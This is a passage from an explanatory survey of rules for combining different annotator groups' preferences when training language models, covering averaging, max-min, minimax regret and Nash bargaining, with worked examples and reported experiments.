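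A more important limitation is that $f$ can use only the rewards of the response it scores. Shirali and colleagues point out that the Borda score meets their condition without being affine, because it also uses the rewards of other responses. A rule based on each type's gain over a fixed policy also meets the condition, because any shift in a type's rewards cancels in the subtraction. A developer can therefore maximize the product of the types' gains, or the smallest gain, without knowing the shifts. The theorem rules out max-min and the Nash product only when they use the raw rewards.

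The theorem also assumes that the noise scale is known and the same for every type. If each type's scale is unknown too, the weighted sum fails the same test. Doubling the minority's rewards in the running example moves the top score from A to C, and a weighted sum passes the test for every such rescaling only if it ignores all types but one. The argument therefore favors the average over rules that need a common zero point, but only for a developer who already has a common scale.

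### Where the average and the Borda score disagree

Pooled training produces a Borda ranking, which can differ from the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common annotator types that have different preferences about summary length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
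| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Ranking by average reward puts the medium summary last, while ranking by Borda score puts it first. Annotators who prefer long summaries choose medium over long only about 5% of the time, but each of the other two types does so 73% of the time, so medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against long and, by symmetry, against short. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", although the effect here is tiny, with a pooled reward for medium about 0.01 higher than for the others. Medium is also the only summary that every type values above zero, so someone who wants a compromise might prefer the Borda ranking.

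Their other example uses a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues treat Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with no stated leaning (7%) as three types. They estimate rewards with the Luce-Shepard model, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. "Not at all likely" has the highest average reward. It is the top answer for Republicans and the second for people with no stated leaning. When all alternatives are equally common, "not too likely" has the highest Borda score, although it is the second or third choice of each group. A modest change in how often each alternative appears changes which one has the highest Borda score.

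This example is weak evidence about strength of preference, because the survey didn't measure how strongly anyone felt. An answer has a high reward for a group only because many members gave it. The example is better evidence that the Borda score is unstable. Across 1,519 Pew questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 and the top answer on 136.

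### Why the average needs to know who answered

The average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% of users slightly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other. Suppose the reward differences are 1 in favor of the first response and 4 against it. The average difference is then $0.7\times1-0.3\times4=-0.5$, so the second response is better on average. But the first response wins

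$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-4)\approx 51.7\%$$

of the comparisons. A population in which everyone prefers the first response by 0.07 would produce the same percentage. The two populations have opposite rankings by average reward, and anonymous answers to this comparison can't distinguish them. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous data, for any continuous model of how people choose.

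Even a little information about the annotators helps, such as knowing which answers came from the same person. If each person judges this pair twice, with independent noise, 37% of people in the divided population choose the first response both times, compared with 27% in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same annotator to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, and then partly correct the training objective.

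If every type answers every comparison, the sum of their rewards can be recovered exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a type's odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ are $e^{\Delta_k}$, where $\Delta_k$ is its reward difference. If the types answer independently, the odds that they all choose $y$ rather than all choosing $y'$ are the product of these, $e^{\sum_k\Delta_k}$. The summed difference can therefore be recovered from the unanimous comparisons alone. In a test with three simulated types that cared only about length, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But this method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons must discard these to converge to the right policy. They suggest that fitting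 a reward model for each type and averaging the models may be more practical.

Aouad and colleagues instead keep the data anonymous and try to recover only the ordering of responses by average reward, not the size of the differences. Their *sign estimator* searches for rewards that order each pair of responses the way most answers do, regardless of the size of the majority. It recovers the correct ordering if people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. Under this symmetry, answers split evenly between two responses with the same average reward, so a majority for one response means that its average is higher.

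Two types of equal size always satisfy this condition, but a 70/30 split satisfies it only if the types agree. In the divided population above, 51.7% of answers favor the first response, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as standard training does. The sign estimator therefore fails on the kind of case that Aouad and colleagues use to criticize standard training.

The sign estimator did better than standard training in an experiment with 200 simulated personas, which a language model played using real people's survey answers. Standard training ranked about 12% of response pairs differently from the personas' average utility, and the sign estimator about 8%, even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry condition. Sorting the personas into two types also improved on standard training, but by less, and using three or five types was worse than using two. On a typical comparison, two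 personas differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given response, so the experiment provides little evidence about populations with large opposing groups.

### What happens to the minority

In the running example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the three responses these scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's contribution | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Minority's contribution | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
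| Average reward | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives A. The majority gets its favorite response, worth 3, and the minority gets its worst, worth 0. If we add a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives each response equal probability, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time and B 27%, which raises the minority's type value to 0.55. At $\beta=1$ it is 1.86, but this increase comes from keeping the policy close to the reference, since the rule itself doesn't protect the minority.

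One objection is that the rule rejects B, which would have given both types a reward of 2, to raise the average by only 0.1. The minority's losses can also add up across prompts, because the weights stay the same however badly a type does. If a thousand prompts had these rewards, the minority would get its worst response on all of them.

A utilitarian can reply that choosing B also leaves some annotators worse off. Among 100 annotators, moving from B to A raises the reward of 70 people by 1 each and lowers the reward of 30 people by 2 each, a total gain of 70 against a loss of 60. Someone who didn't know which type they would belong to would expect a reward of 2.1 from A and 2.0 from B. This doesn't settle whether A is better, because people may disagree about how cautious such a person should be. Greaves notes that the philosopher John Rawls thought such a person would choose the option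 with the best worst case.

Another reply is that the rule does protect minorities when they have more at stake. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The reward difference is 0.5 for the majority and 10.5 for the minority. The response the minority prefers has the higher average reward, while the one the majority prefers has the higher Borda score.

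This protection depends on measuring strong preferences accurately. In that example, the minority prevails if its reward difference is greater than 4.5, which means its members choose the inoffensive response more than 98.9% of the time. A few careless answers could bring the fitted difference below that level. The protection also fails if annotators report something other than their own stake in the outcome. Tan and colleagues give the example of annotators who rate harmfulness but mostly don't notice certain kinds of discrimination. Averaging their ratings would treat discriminatory responses as acceptable, even if those responses seriously hurt the people they target.

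A developer can also maximize the average while guaranteeing every group a minimum reward, as Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. If the minority must get at least 1 in the running example, the best policy is an even lottery between A and B. It gives the majority 2.5 and the minority 1, and the average falls only from 2.1 to 2.05. The developer still has to choose the minimum, since neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the comparison data determines it.

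## The egalitarian rule: maximize the value to the worst-off type

Under the egalitarian rule, or *max-min*, with the usual penalty, the developer solves

$$\max_\pi\Big[\min_k V_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

In the running example, without the penalty, the best policy always gives B, and both types get a value of 2. Moving probability from B to A lowers the minority's value, and moving it to C lowers the majority's.

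### Why the worst-off might come first

The best-known argument for this rule comes from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi assumed that such a person has an equal chance of being anyone, and so would maximize average welfare. Rawls argued that people in this position have no basis for assigning probabilities and would avoid principles that could leave them with an intolerable life. They would accept inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged.

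This argument applies only partly to annotator types. A developer usually knows each type's share, so there is little reason to disregard the probabilities as unknown. The worry about intolerable outcomes applies when a bad response could do serious harm, but not when types disagree about the length of a summary. Rawls also meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small decisions.

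Sen gave a different reason, based on people who get less out of the same resources. Suppose a disability halves the well-being someone gets from any income. Maximizing total well-being would give this person less income than others, because others would benefit more from the money. Sen thought this was inequitable.

An annotator type could be in a similar position. If we halve the minority's rewards in the running example, A still has the highest average, but the max-min policy changes from B to a lottery with 71% B and 29% C, because the minority is now the worse-off type under B. That change seems fair if the minority really gets less out of every response. But if its annotators were only less careful, the majority gets less reward because of a measurement error.

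### Ties and leximin

The egalitarian rule depends only on the value to the worst-off type, so it can rank two policies equally even when one Pareto-dominates the other. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, treat this violation of the Pareto principle as a drawback of the rule.

Suppose we add a third type, which gets 3 from each of A, B and C. We also add a second version of B, which gives the first two types the same values as the original but gives the third type 4. The lowest type value is 2 for both versions, so they tie. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest values in turn, so it ranks the second version, with values 2, 2 and 4, above the original, with 2, 2 and 3. A developer can find the leximin policy in stages, by maximizing the lowest value, then maximizing the next-lowest while holding the lowest at its maximum, and so on.

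A KL penalty makes the best max-min policy unique, so leximin has no ties to break. The policy can still be wasteful because the third type has no influence on training, so the two versions of B keep their relative odds from the reference policy. If the reference policy rarely gave the second version, the trained policy will rarely give it either.

The *generalized Gini* rule, which Mandal and Gan also study, avoids this. It sorts the type values from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights on lower values. As long as every weight is positive, an improvement for any type raises the score. In the original two-type example, B is the best policy whenever the lower value has a weight above 0.6, so the rule can protect the minority without completely ignoring the better-off type.

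### How training finds the weights

The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on that number. If $\lambda$ is a list of nonnegative weights that sum to one, the max-min problem is therefore

$$\max_\pi\min_\lambda\Big[\sum_k\lambda_kV_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

This is a game between a developer who picks the policy and an opponent who picks the weights to make the score as low as possible. The score is concave in $\pi$ and linear in $\lambda$, so by the minimax theorem the result is the same if the opponent moves first:

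$$\min_\lambda\max_\pi\Big[\sum_k\lambda_kV_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

For fixed weights, the inner problem is ordinary training on a weighted sum of rewards. Call its solution $\pi_\lambda$. Substituting the closed form for $\pi_\lambda$ gives the score

$$G(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k\lambda_kr_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The derivative of $G$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $V_k(\pi_\lambda)$, so the opponent can lower $G$ by moving weight from a type with a higher value to a type with a lower one. At the minimum, no such move lowers $G$, so all types with positive weight have the same value, and no other type has a lower one.

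A developer can search for these weights during training. After each policy step, they multiply each type's weight by $\exp(-\eta V_k)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one. Weight then accumulates on the worst-off types.

In the running example, B has the highest weighted score when the majority's weight is between 0.60 and 0.67. Outside this range, the developer could score more than 2 with A or C, so the opponent chooses a weight within it. The majority's population share of 0.7 is just above this range, so A has the highest average score.

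With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the majority's weight is 0.63. The policy gives B 64% of the time, A 22% and C 13%, and both types get 1.96. At $\beta=1$ the weight is 0.69, so max-min training and average-reward training lead to almost the same policy.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied this rule to language models. They first learn the types by fitting several reward models at once. Each annotator goes to the reward model that best predicts their choices, each model is then refitted to its own annotators, and the two steps alternate until the assignments settle. The policy training is a loop:

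1. Estimate each type's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Find the type with the lowest one.
3. Take a policy step that raises this type's reward, with a KL penalty, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.
4. Repeat.

Each step serves only one type, but the policy can still reach a compromise that is no type's favorite. Suppose that a step adds a small multiple of the type's rewards to the responses' log-probabilities, which are then rescaled. After 63 steps for the majority and 37 for the minority, A has gained 189 units, B 200 and C 185, so B is ahead. The fraction of steps that each type receives acts as its weight. The steps have to be small, because a policy that jumped to the chosen type's favorite every time would switch between A and C and never give B.

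The loop in the published algorithm compares average rewards without normalizing them, so which type counts as worst off depends partly on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model.

In a first experiment, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews for two simulated groups of annotators. 80% of the annotators preferred positive reviews, and the rest preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

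The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who had conflicting instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a single reward model to mixtures of two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

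At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip. Most of the decline occurs by 2:1.

They then trained policies and asked GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with the original model's, using each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates in percent for the two groups in each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
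|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min did better for both groups in every dataset, and its advantage over the 10:1 baseline was large for the minority. But the max-min reward models seem to have been trained on data from users split evenly between the groups, so the 1:1 baseline is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the gains on P3 were only about 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points.

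The experiment also changes two things at once, since max-min training uses separate reward models and then takes their minimum. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the average of the same reward models, which would have shown how much the minimum contributes. The paper's main theorem proves that a single reward model must misrepresent a sufficiently distinctive group, and that the guaranteed error grows as the group's share shrinks. This is a reason to learn a separate reward model for each type, but it doesn't favor the minimum over other rules for combining them.

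### Minimizing the largest regret

A developer can avoid the arbitrary zero points by measuring what each type loses relative to its own best policy $\pi_k^*$. This loss is the type's *regret*,

$$R_k(\pi)=V_k(\pi_k^*)-V_k(\pi),$$

and the *minimax regret* rule minimizes the largest one. Adding a constant to a type's rewards raises both terms equally, so its regret stays the same. Doubling the rewards doubles the regret, so the types still need a common scale.

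In the running example, the best possible values are 3 for the majority and 5 for the minority. Always giving B has a regret of 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority. Moving 40% of the probability to C brings both regrets to 1.8, which is the lowest possible maximum. Maximizing the smallest gain over a fixed policy, such as the reference policy, also cancels the shifts. All three approaches are egalitarian, but they lead to different policies.

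| What the developer equalizes | Best policy | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw type values | B | 2 | 2 |
| Gains over an even lottery of A, B and C | 87% B, 13% C | 1.73 | 2.40 |
| Regrets | 60% B, 40% C | 1.20 | 3.20 |

Errors in scale have opposite effects under max-min and minimax regret. Doubling the minority's rewards makes it seem better off, so its value on the original scale falls from 2 to 1.2 under max-min. Doubling also makes the minority's losses seem larger, so its value rises from 3.2 to about 3.9 under minimax regret.

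Regret also depends on responses the policy never gives, which is another drawback. Suppose we add a response D, worth −10 to the majority and 8 to the minority. The minority's best possible value rises to 8, so its regret goes up by 3 under every policy. The best policy by regret is now to give C every time, with a regret of 3 for each type. Adding D therefore lowers the majority's value from 1.2 to 0, even though the policy never gives D. The best policy under max-min is still B.

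Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use minimax regret to train a single policy. Their method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. EM-DPO first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and trains one policy per type. The closed form for the best policy implies that $\beta\log(\pi_k^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals type $k$'s reward minus a constant for each prompt. These constants are unknown but cancel in the regrets, so the regrets can be computed from the policies without reward models. A second stage then trains the shared policy, giving more weight to types with large regrets.

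The method was tested on simulated users whose answers followed survey results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. With it, the largest regret of any type was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO on the pooled data and 3.54 for an even mixture of the type-specific policies. On a synthetic personality dataset, the corresponding numbers were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26.

These results show that the method reduces the quantity it targets, but not that people would prefer the resulting policy. The experiments also use a simplified version of the method, which fits the shared policy to reweighted comparisons from all the types. This leads to a Borda-like ranking rather than a weighted sum of rewards, so it may miss the policy with the lowest maximum regret.

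### Training on the worst group's loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to prediction errors instead of type values. They compute the DPO loss on each group's comparisons and minimize the largest loss, again increasing the weights of groups that do badly. For a simple class of policies, they prove that the method converges to the lowest possible worst-group loss. In an experiment with Gemma-2B and survey answers from five countries, the method lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy compared with unweighted training.

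The method also adds the group's label to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. The groups then compete for training effort and model capacity, but they don't have to share a response. The results are therefore little help in choosing between A, B and C for everyone.

A high loss also doesn't mean that a group is badly off. If a group's annotators choose at random, the average loss on their comparisons can't fall below 0.69. For a group that chooses the same response 95% of the time, it can fall to about 0.20. Worst-group training can therefore concentrate on the random group, where there is nothing left to learn. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for supervised learning in general and proposes subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss before taking the maximum.

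*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) also compares each group with its own best option, but it divides the welfare the group would get from its best fixed lottery by the welfare it actually gets. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the group's welfare but does depend on its zero point, and the reverse is true of regret. The paper's policy also uses information about each user's groups, so it is another way of personalizing responses.

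Their experiment gives some evidence that pooled training can hurt subgroups. It used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. A ratio of 1 means that a group does as well as under its best lottery, and higher ratios are worse. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.28 for a policy trained on everyone's comparisons, 1.12 for an untrained policy that picked coffees at random, and 1.08 for a policy that used group information.

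### When one type decides the outcome

Max-min can give a single hard-to-please type control over the policy. Suppose a third type joins the original example and gets a reward of 0 from A and B and 0.5 from C. The max-min policy then gives C six times out of seven and A otherwise, however few people the third type contains. The majority's value falls from 2 to 0.43, and the third type's rises from 0 to 0.43. In the weighted sum that produces this policy, the third type has 86% of the weight.

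A strict egalitarian could accept this if the third type really were so badly off. Rawls, however, measured advantage by goods such as income and opportunity, partly so that people with expensive tastes would have no claim to a larger share. Reward models have no such safeguard, and we can't tell from comparisons whether the third type is badly off or just has a low zero point. Minimax regret handles this case better. The third type can never lose more than 0.5, so adding it leaves the lottery of 60% B and 40% C unchanged.

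A badly estimated type can have the same effect. Suppose a policy gives each of ten types a value of exactly 2, and the developer's estimate for each type has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate will be about 1.2 on average, and the next training step will serve whichever type has the most negative error. The average of the ten estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.16. Drawing new responses at every step averages out sampling noise, but not errors in the reward models.

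Small types are especially vulnerable because they provide the fewest comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that very fine clusters may each contain too little data. Ignoring all but one type at each step may also make training less effective. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) found in *APPA* that this approach often left even the worst-off group worse off than a method that gave every group some weight did.

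A blend of the average and the minimum is less extreme. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the pure worst case can be too conservative, so they propose a trade-off of this kind for their loss. In the two-type example, putting 5% of the weight on the minimum is enough to move the best policy from A to B. But adding the third type, even as a negligible share of the population, makes A the best policy again, because the minimum is then 0 under both policies.

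### Ignoring numbers

Max-min also ignores how many people belong to each type. In the two-type example, B is the best policy under max-min whether the minority is 30% or 0.3% of annotators. At 0.3%, moving from A to B takes 1 from each of 997 people in every thousand and gives 2 to each of the other three. Sen criticized leximin on similar grounds, because even a tiny gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to people who remain better off.

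Adding population weights to a strongly inequality-averse rule doesn't solve the problem. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026), a paper on collecting preferences with limited feedback, proves that weighted and unweighted rules select the same max-min allocation once inequality aversion is strong enough. Similarly, in the running example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the isoelastic rule at $\alpha=-9$ gives A only 1% of the time and B otherwise.

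Defenders can reply that small groups need protection because they lose whenever a rule weights types by size. On this view, max-min guarantees each type a minimum that the others can't outvote. The reply is most persuasive when a type has something serious at stake, such as whether the model will insult its members. It is weaker when the types come from a clustering algorithm, since the developer's choice of clusters then determines who gets the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a type's average, so individual members can still do much worse.

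## The Nash product: maximize the product of the types' gains

The Nash product scores a policy by how far it lifts each type above a starting level. If type $k$ starts from $d_k$, the developer solves

$$\max_\pi\;\prod_k\big(V_k(\pi)-d_k\big)^{w_k}$$

over the policies that leave no type below its starting level. The list of starting levels is the *disagreement point*. With a KL penalty, the natural objective is the logarithm, $\sum_k w_k\log(V_k(\pi)-d_k)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. With equal weights, raising one type's gain from 1 to 2 then counts for as much as raising another's from 10 to 20.

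The rule's main attraction is that the types' rewards don't need a common scale, since rescaling one type's rewards multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. Adding a constant to a type's rewards doesn't change the scores either, provided that each $d_k$ is the value of an actual policy or response.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a deal that either of them can refuse. Each person's utility comes from preferences over lotteries, so its shift and scale are arbitrary. Nash fixes the shift by giving the outcome without cooperation a utility of zero, and leaves the scale free. The solution must then meet three conditions:

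1. *Efficiency*: no available deal is better for both people.
2. *Symmetry*: if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible utilities unchanged, both get the same utility.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

Modern versions of Nash's axioms, such as the one in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025), include invariance to shift and scale as a fourth axiom.

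Only the product of gains meets all these conditions, and the running example shows why. With equal weights and a disagreement value of 0 for each type (the reward of its worst response), the product is highest at 5/6 B and 1/6 C, where the majority gets 1.67 and the minority 2.5. Rescaling each type's rewards so that both of these values become 1 gives the majority and minority 1.8 and 0 from A, 1.2 and 0.8 from B, and 0 and 2 from C. The two types' rewards add up to at most 2 for every response, and so for every lottery.

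All these outcomes fit inside a larger bargaining problem that treats the types symmetrically and still allows no total above 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution to the larger problem gives each type 1. That outcome is also available in the original problem, so by independence it is the solution there too. The argument works in general because no lottery can have a total above 2. If one did, moving slightly toward it from (1, 1) would raise the product above 1, but (1, 1) was chosen because it has the largest product.

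Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the product would fall from 60 to 56, because Jack's gain is so much smaller. The totals mean little, because the units of these utilities are arbitrary. If we triple all of Jack's utilities, the total becomes higher when Jack gets the ball, while the ranking by product stays the same.

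Dropping symmetry allows unequal weights. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) give a short derivation in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*. Multiplying someone's utility by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so a ranking unaffected by scale must be unaffected by additive shifts in the logarithms. The exchange rate between one person's log gain and another's is then the same everywhere, so the rule is a weighted sum of logs. The same argument led from unknown shifts to a weighted sum of rewards, but here it applies to log gains.

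In the running example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make the best policy 90% B and 10% A, with values of 2.1 and 1.8. A developer who can't decide between these weights and equal ones could use one of Nakada and Nakamura's weaker rules, which rejects a policy only if another has a higher product under every weighting in a chosen set. This rule keeps every mixture from 5/6 B and 1/6 C, through B alone, to 90% B and 10% A.

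### Where the disagreement point comes from

When two people bargain, the disagreement point is what happens if they walk away. Annotator types can't walk away, and the developer will train some policy even if they disagree. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's solution into a rule for ranking social outcomes. The rule measures gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, so it doesn't need to assume a negotiation, but someone still has to choose that state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the disagreement point in reinforcement learning as a fallback that the designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit."

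Research on training with several objectives measures gains from different starting points. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes work by Navon and colleagues that treats each training update as a bargain among tasks, where the disagreement point is to make no update. Gains from earlier updates don't count in later bargains. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first trains the objectives competitively, then measures each one's gain from the end of that phase.

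For a language model, the reference policy is a natural candidate for the disagreement point, because everyone would get it without preference training. The table below compares four disagreement points in the running example, with equal weights and no KL penalty.

| Disagreement point | Majority's and minority's starting levels | Best policy | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
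| Each type's worst response | 0 and 0 | 83% B, 17% C | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Reference: A, B and C equally often | 1.67 and 2.33 | 86% B, 14% C | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Reference: 50% A, 25% B, 25% C | 2.00 and 1.75 | 94% B, 6% A | 2.06 | 1.88 |
| Reference: 25% A, 25% B, 50% C | 1.25 and 3.00 | 65% B, 35% C | 1.29 | 3.06 |

A reference policy that already favors one type leads to a trained policy that favors it too, as the last two rows show. If the reference model was trained on text that mostly reflects the majority's tastes, the majority starts the bargain with an advantage. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether any type is entitled to keep the advantage it has under the reference policy.

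The reference policy can also leave little room for both types to gain. With an equal lottery as the disagreement point, a mixture of B and C is better than the lottery for both types only if C's share is between 11% and 17%. Changing the weights from 50/50 to 70/30 therefore only lowers C's share from 14% to 13%. If the reference policy always gives B, no policy is better for both types, and the product is zero at best. Nash excludes such cases by assumption. They should be less common over many prompts, because a type can lose on one prompt and gain on another.

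Starting from each type's worst response avoids this problem, but the best policy then depends on which responses the developer considers. Suppose the list includes a string of gibberish worth −10 to both types. The starting levels drop to −10, and with equal weights the best policy now gives C every time, although it never gives the gibberish. The independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because it assumes the disagreement point stays fixed.

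### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

Independence is the most controversial of Nash's axioms. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson's objection that if the deals that disappear were mostly good for one person, the compromise may reasonably move against that person. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that another set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution for two people. In place of independence, they require that when new deals become possible and one person's best achievable utility stays the same, the other person doesn't end up worse off.

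Their solution equalizes each type's gain as a fraction of the largest gain it could get:

$$\frac{V_1(\pi)-d_1}{V_1^{\max}-d_1}=\frac{V_2(\pi)-d_2}{V_2^{\max}-d_2}.$$

The types' shifts and scales cancel here too. With starting levels of 0, the running example's solution is 79% B and 21% C, which gives each type 53% of its maximum. The equal-weight Nash policy is almost the same.

The two solutions respond differently when the options change. Suppose a safety rule limits C to one response in six. The Nash policy already uses C that often, so it doesn't change. But the minority's best achievable value has fallen from 5 to 2.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky policy moves to 88% B and 12% A, and the minority's value drops from 2.63 to 1.76. Thomson's objection supports the Kalai-Smorodinsky adjustment. Someone who thinks the safety rule removed only options nobody was going to use will prefer the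 Nash solution.

The scale of a type's rewards doesn't affect either solution, but the shape of those rewards does. Garrido-Merchán divides a pie between one person whose utility equals their share and another whose utility is the square root of theirs. The second person gets a third of the pie under the Nash product and 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. A small slice already gives the second person most of the benefit, so enlarging it adds little to the product.

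### A type with little gain pulls hardest

The training weights work as before, except that a type's gain replaces its raw value, so a small gain means a large weight. With the logarithmic objective, they are

$$\lambda_k=\frac{w_k}{V_k(\pi)-d_k}.$$

Gupta and colleagues write the Nash solution as the same kind of update, with each agent's gradient divided by that agent's gain. Recent reinforcement learning experiments also weight objectives this way.

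Rearranging the formula gives $\lambda_k(V_k-d_k)=w_k$. With the weights $\lambda_k$, each type's gain contributes $w_k$ to the total, which connects the Nash product to the idea of fair shares.

Training usually starts from the reference policy. If that policy is also the disagreement point, every gain starts at zero and the weights are undefined. The best policy still exists as long as some policy is better than the reference for every type, but the developer needs another way to begin, such as maximizing the smallest gain until all gains are positive. The developer could also lower each $d_k$ slightly, by a fixed fraction of the spread in that type's rewards. Subtracting the same amount from every $d_k$ would make the result depend on the scale of each type's rewards again.

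Small gains remain a problem later in training. When the disagreement point is an equal lottery, the majority's gain at the best policy is only 0.056. Underestimating that gain by 0.03 would more than double the majority's weight, and overestimating it by 0.03 would cut the weight by about a third. Underestimating it by more than 0.056 would make the estimated gain negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

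An early objection to the rule as a standard of welfare, made by Ng (1981) in *Bentham or Nash?*, was that this same feature can let a tiny change for someone with very low welfare outweigh enormous changes for others. With equal weights, raising one type's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for cutting another's from 100 to 51.

A small weight limits how much a type with low rewards can lower the others' rewards, although it doesn't remove the type's influence. The hard-to-please type from the earlier example gets 0 from A and B and 0.5 from C. Under max-min, adding this type lowers the majority's value from 2 to 0.43, however few people it contains. Under the equal-weight Nash product with starting levels of 0, the policy becomes one third A and two thirds C, and the majority gets 1. But if the third type has a weight of 1% and the other two split the rest 70/30, the policy is 74% B, 20% A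 and 6% C. The majority then gets 2.08 and the minority 1.78, almost as much as without the third type.

### Learning the rewards and choosing a policy

Zhong and colleagues study how much data a developer needs to find a good policy under the Nash product. They assume that the developer knows each annotator's type and that the reward of a response is linear in a list of $D$ features, such as a pretrained model's internal representation of the prompt and response:

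$$r_k(x,y)=\theta_k^\top\phi(x,y)+C_0.$$

They also assume that the types' coefficients $\theta_k$ are combinations of the same $L$ directions, with $L$ much smaller than $D$. For example, the types might disagree about how much they value brevity, warmth and caution but not about what these qualities are. Comparisons from every type then help to find the shared directions. In their simulation, with 24 types, 24 features and three directions, the model has 144 coefficients instead of the 576 needed for 24 separate reward functions.

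The method has three steps:

1. Fit the shared directions and each type's coefficients to all the comparisons together.
2. Build a confidence set for each type, containing the coefficients that remain plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy by its Nash product under the worst plausible coefficients, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step makes the method *pessimistic*, which protects against policies that look good only because few comparisons tested the responses they give. Since the product rises with every type's value, the worst case uses the lowest plausible value for each type. A type with little data therefore seems worse off than it probably is, and the Nash product gives it more weight.

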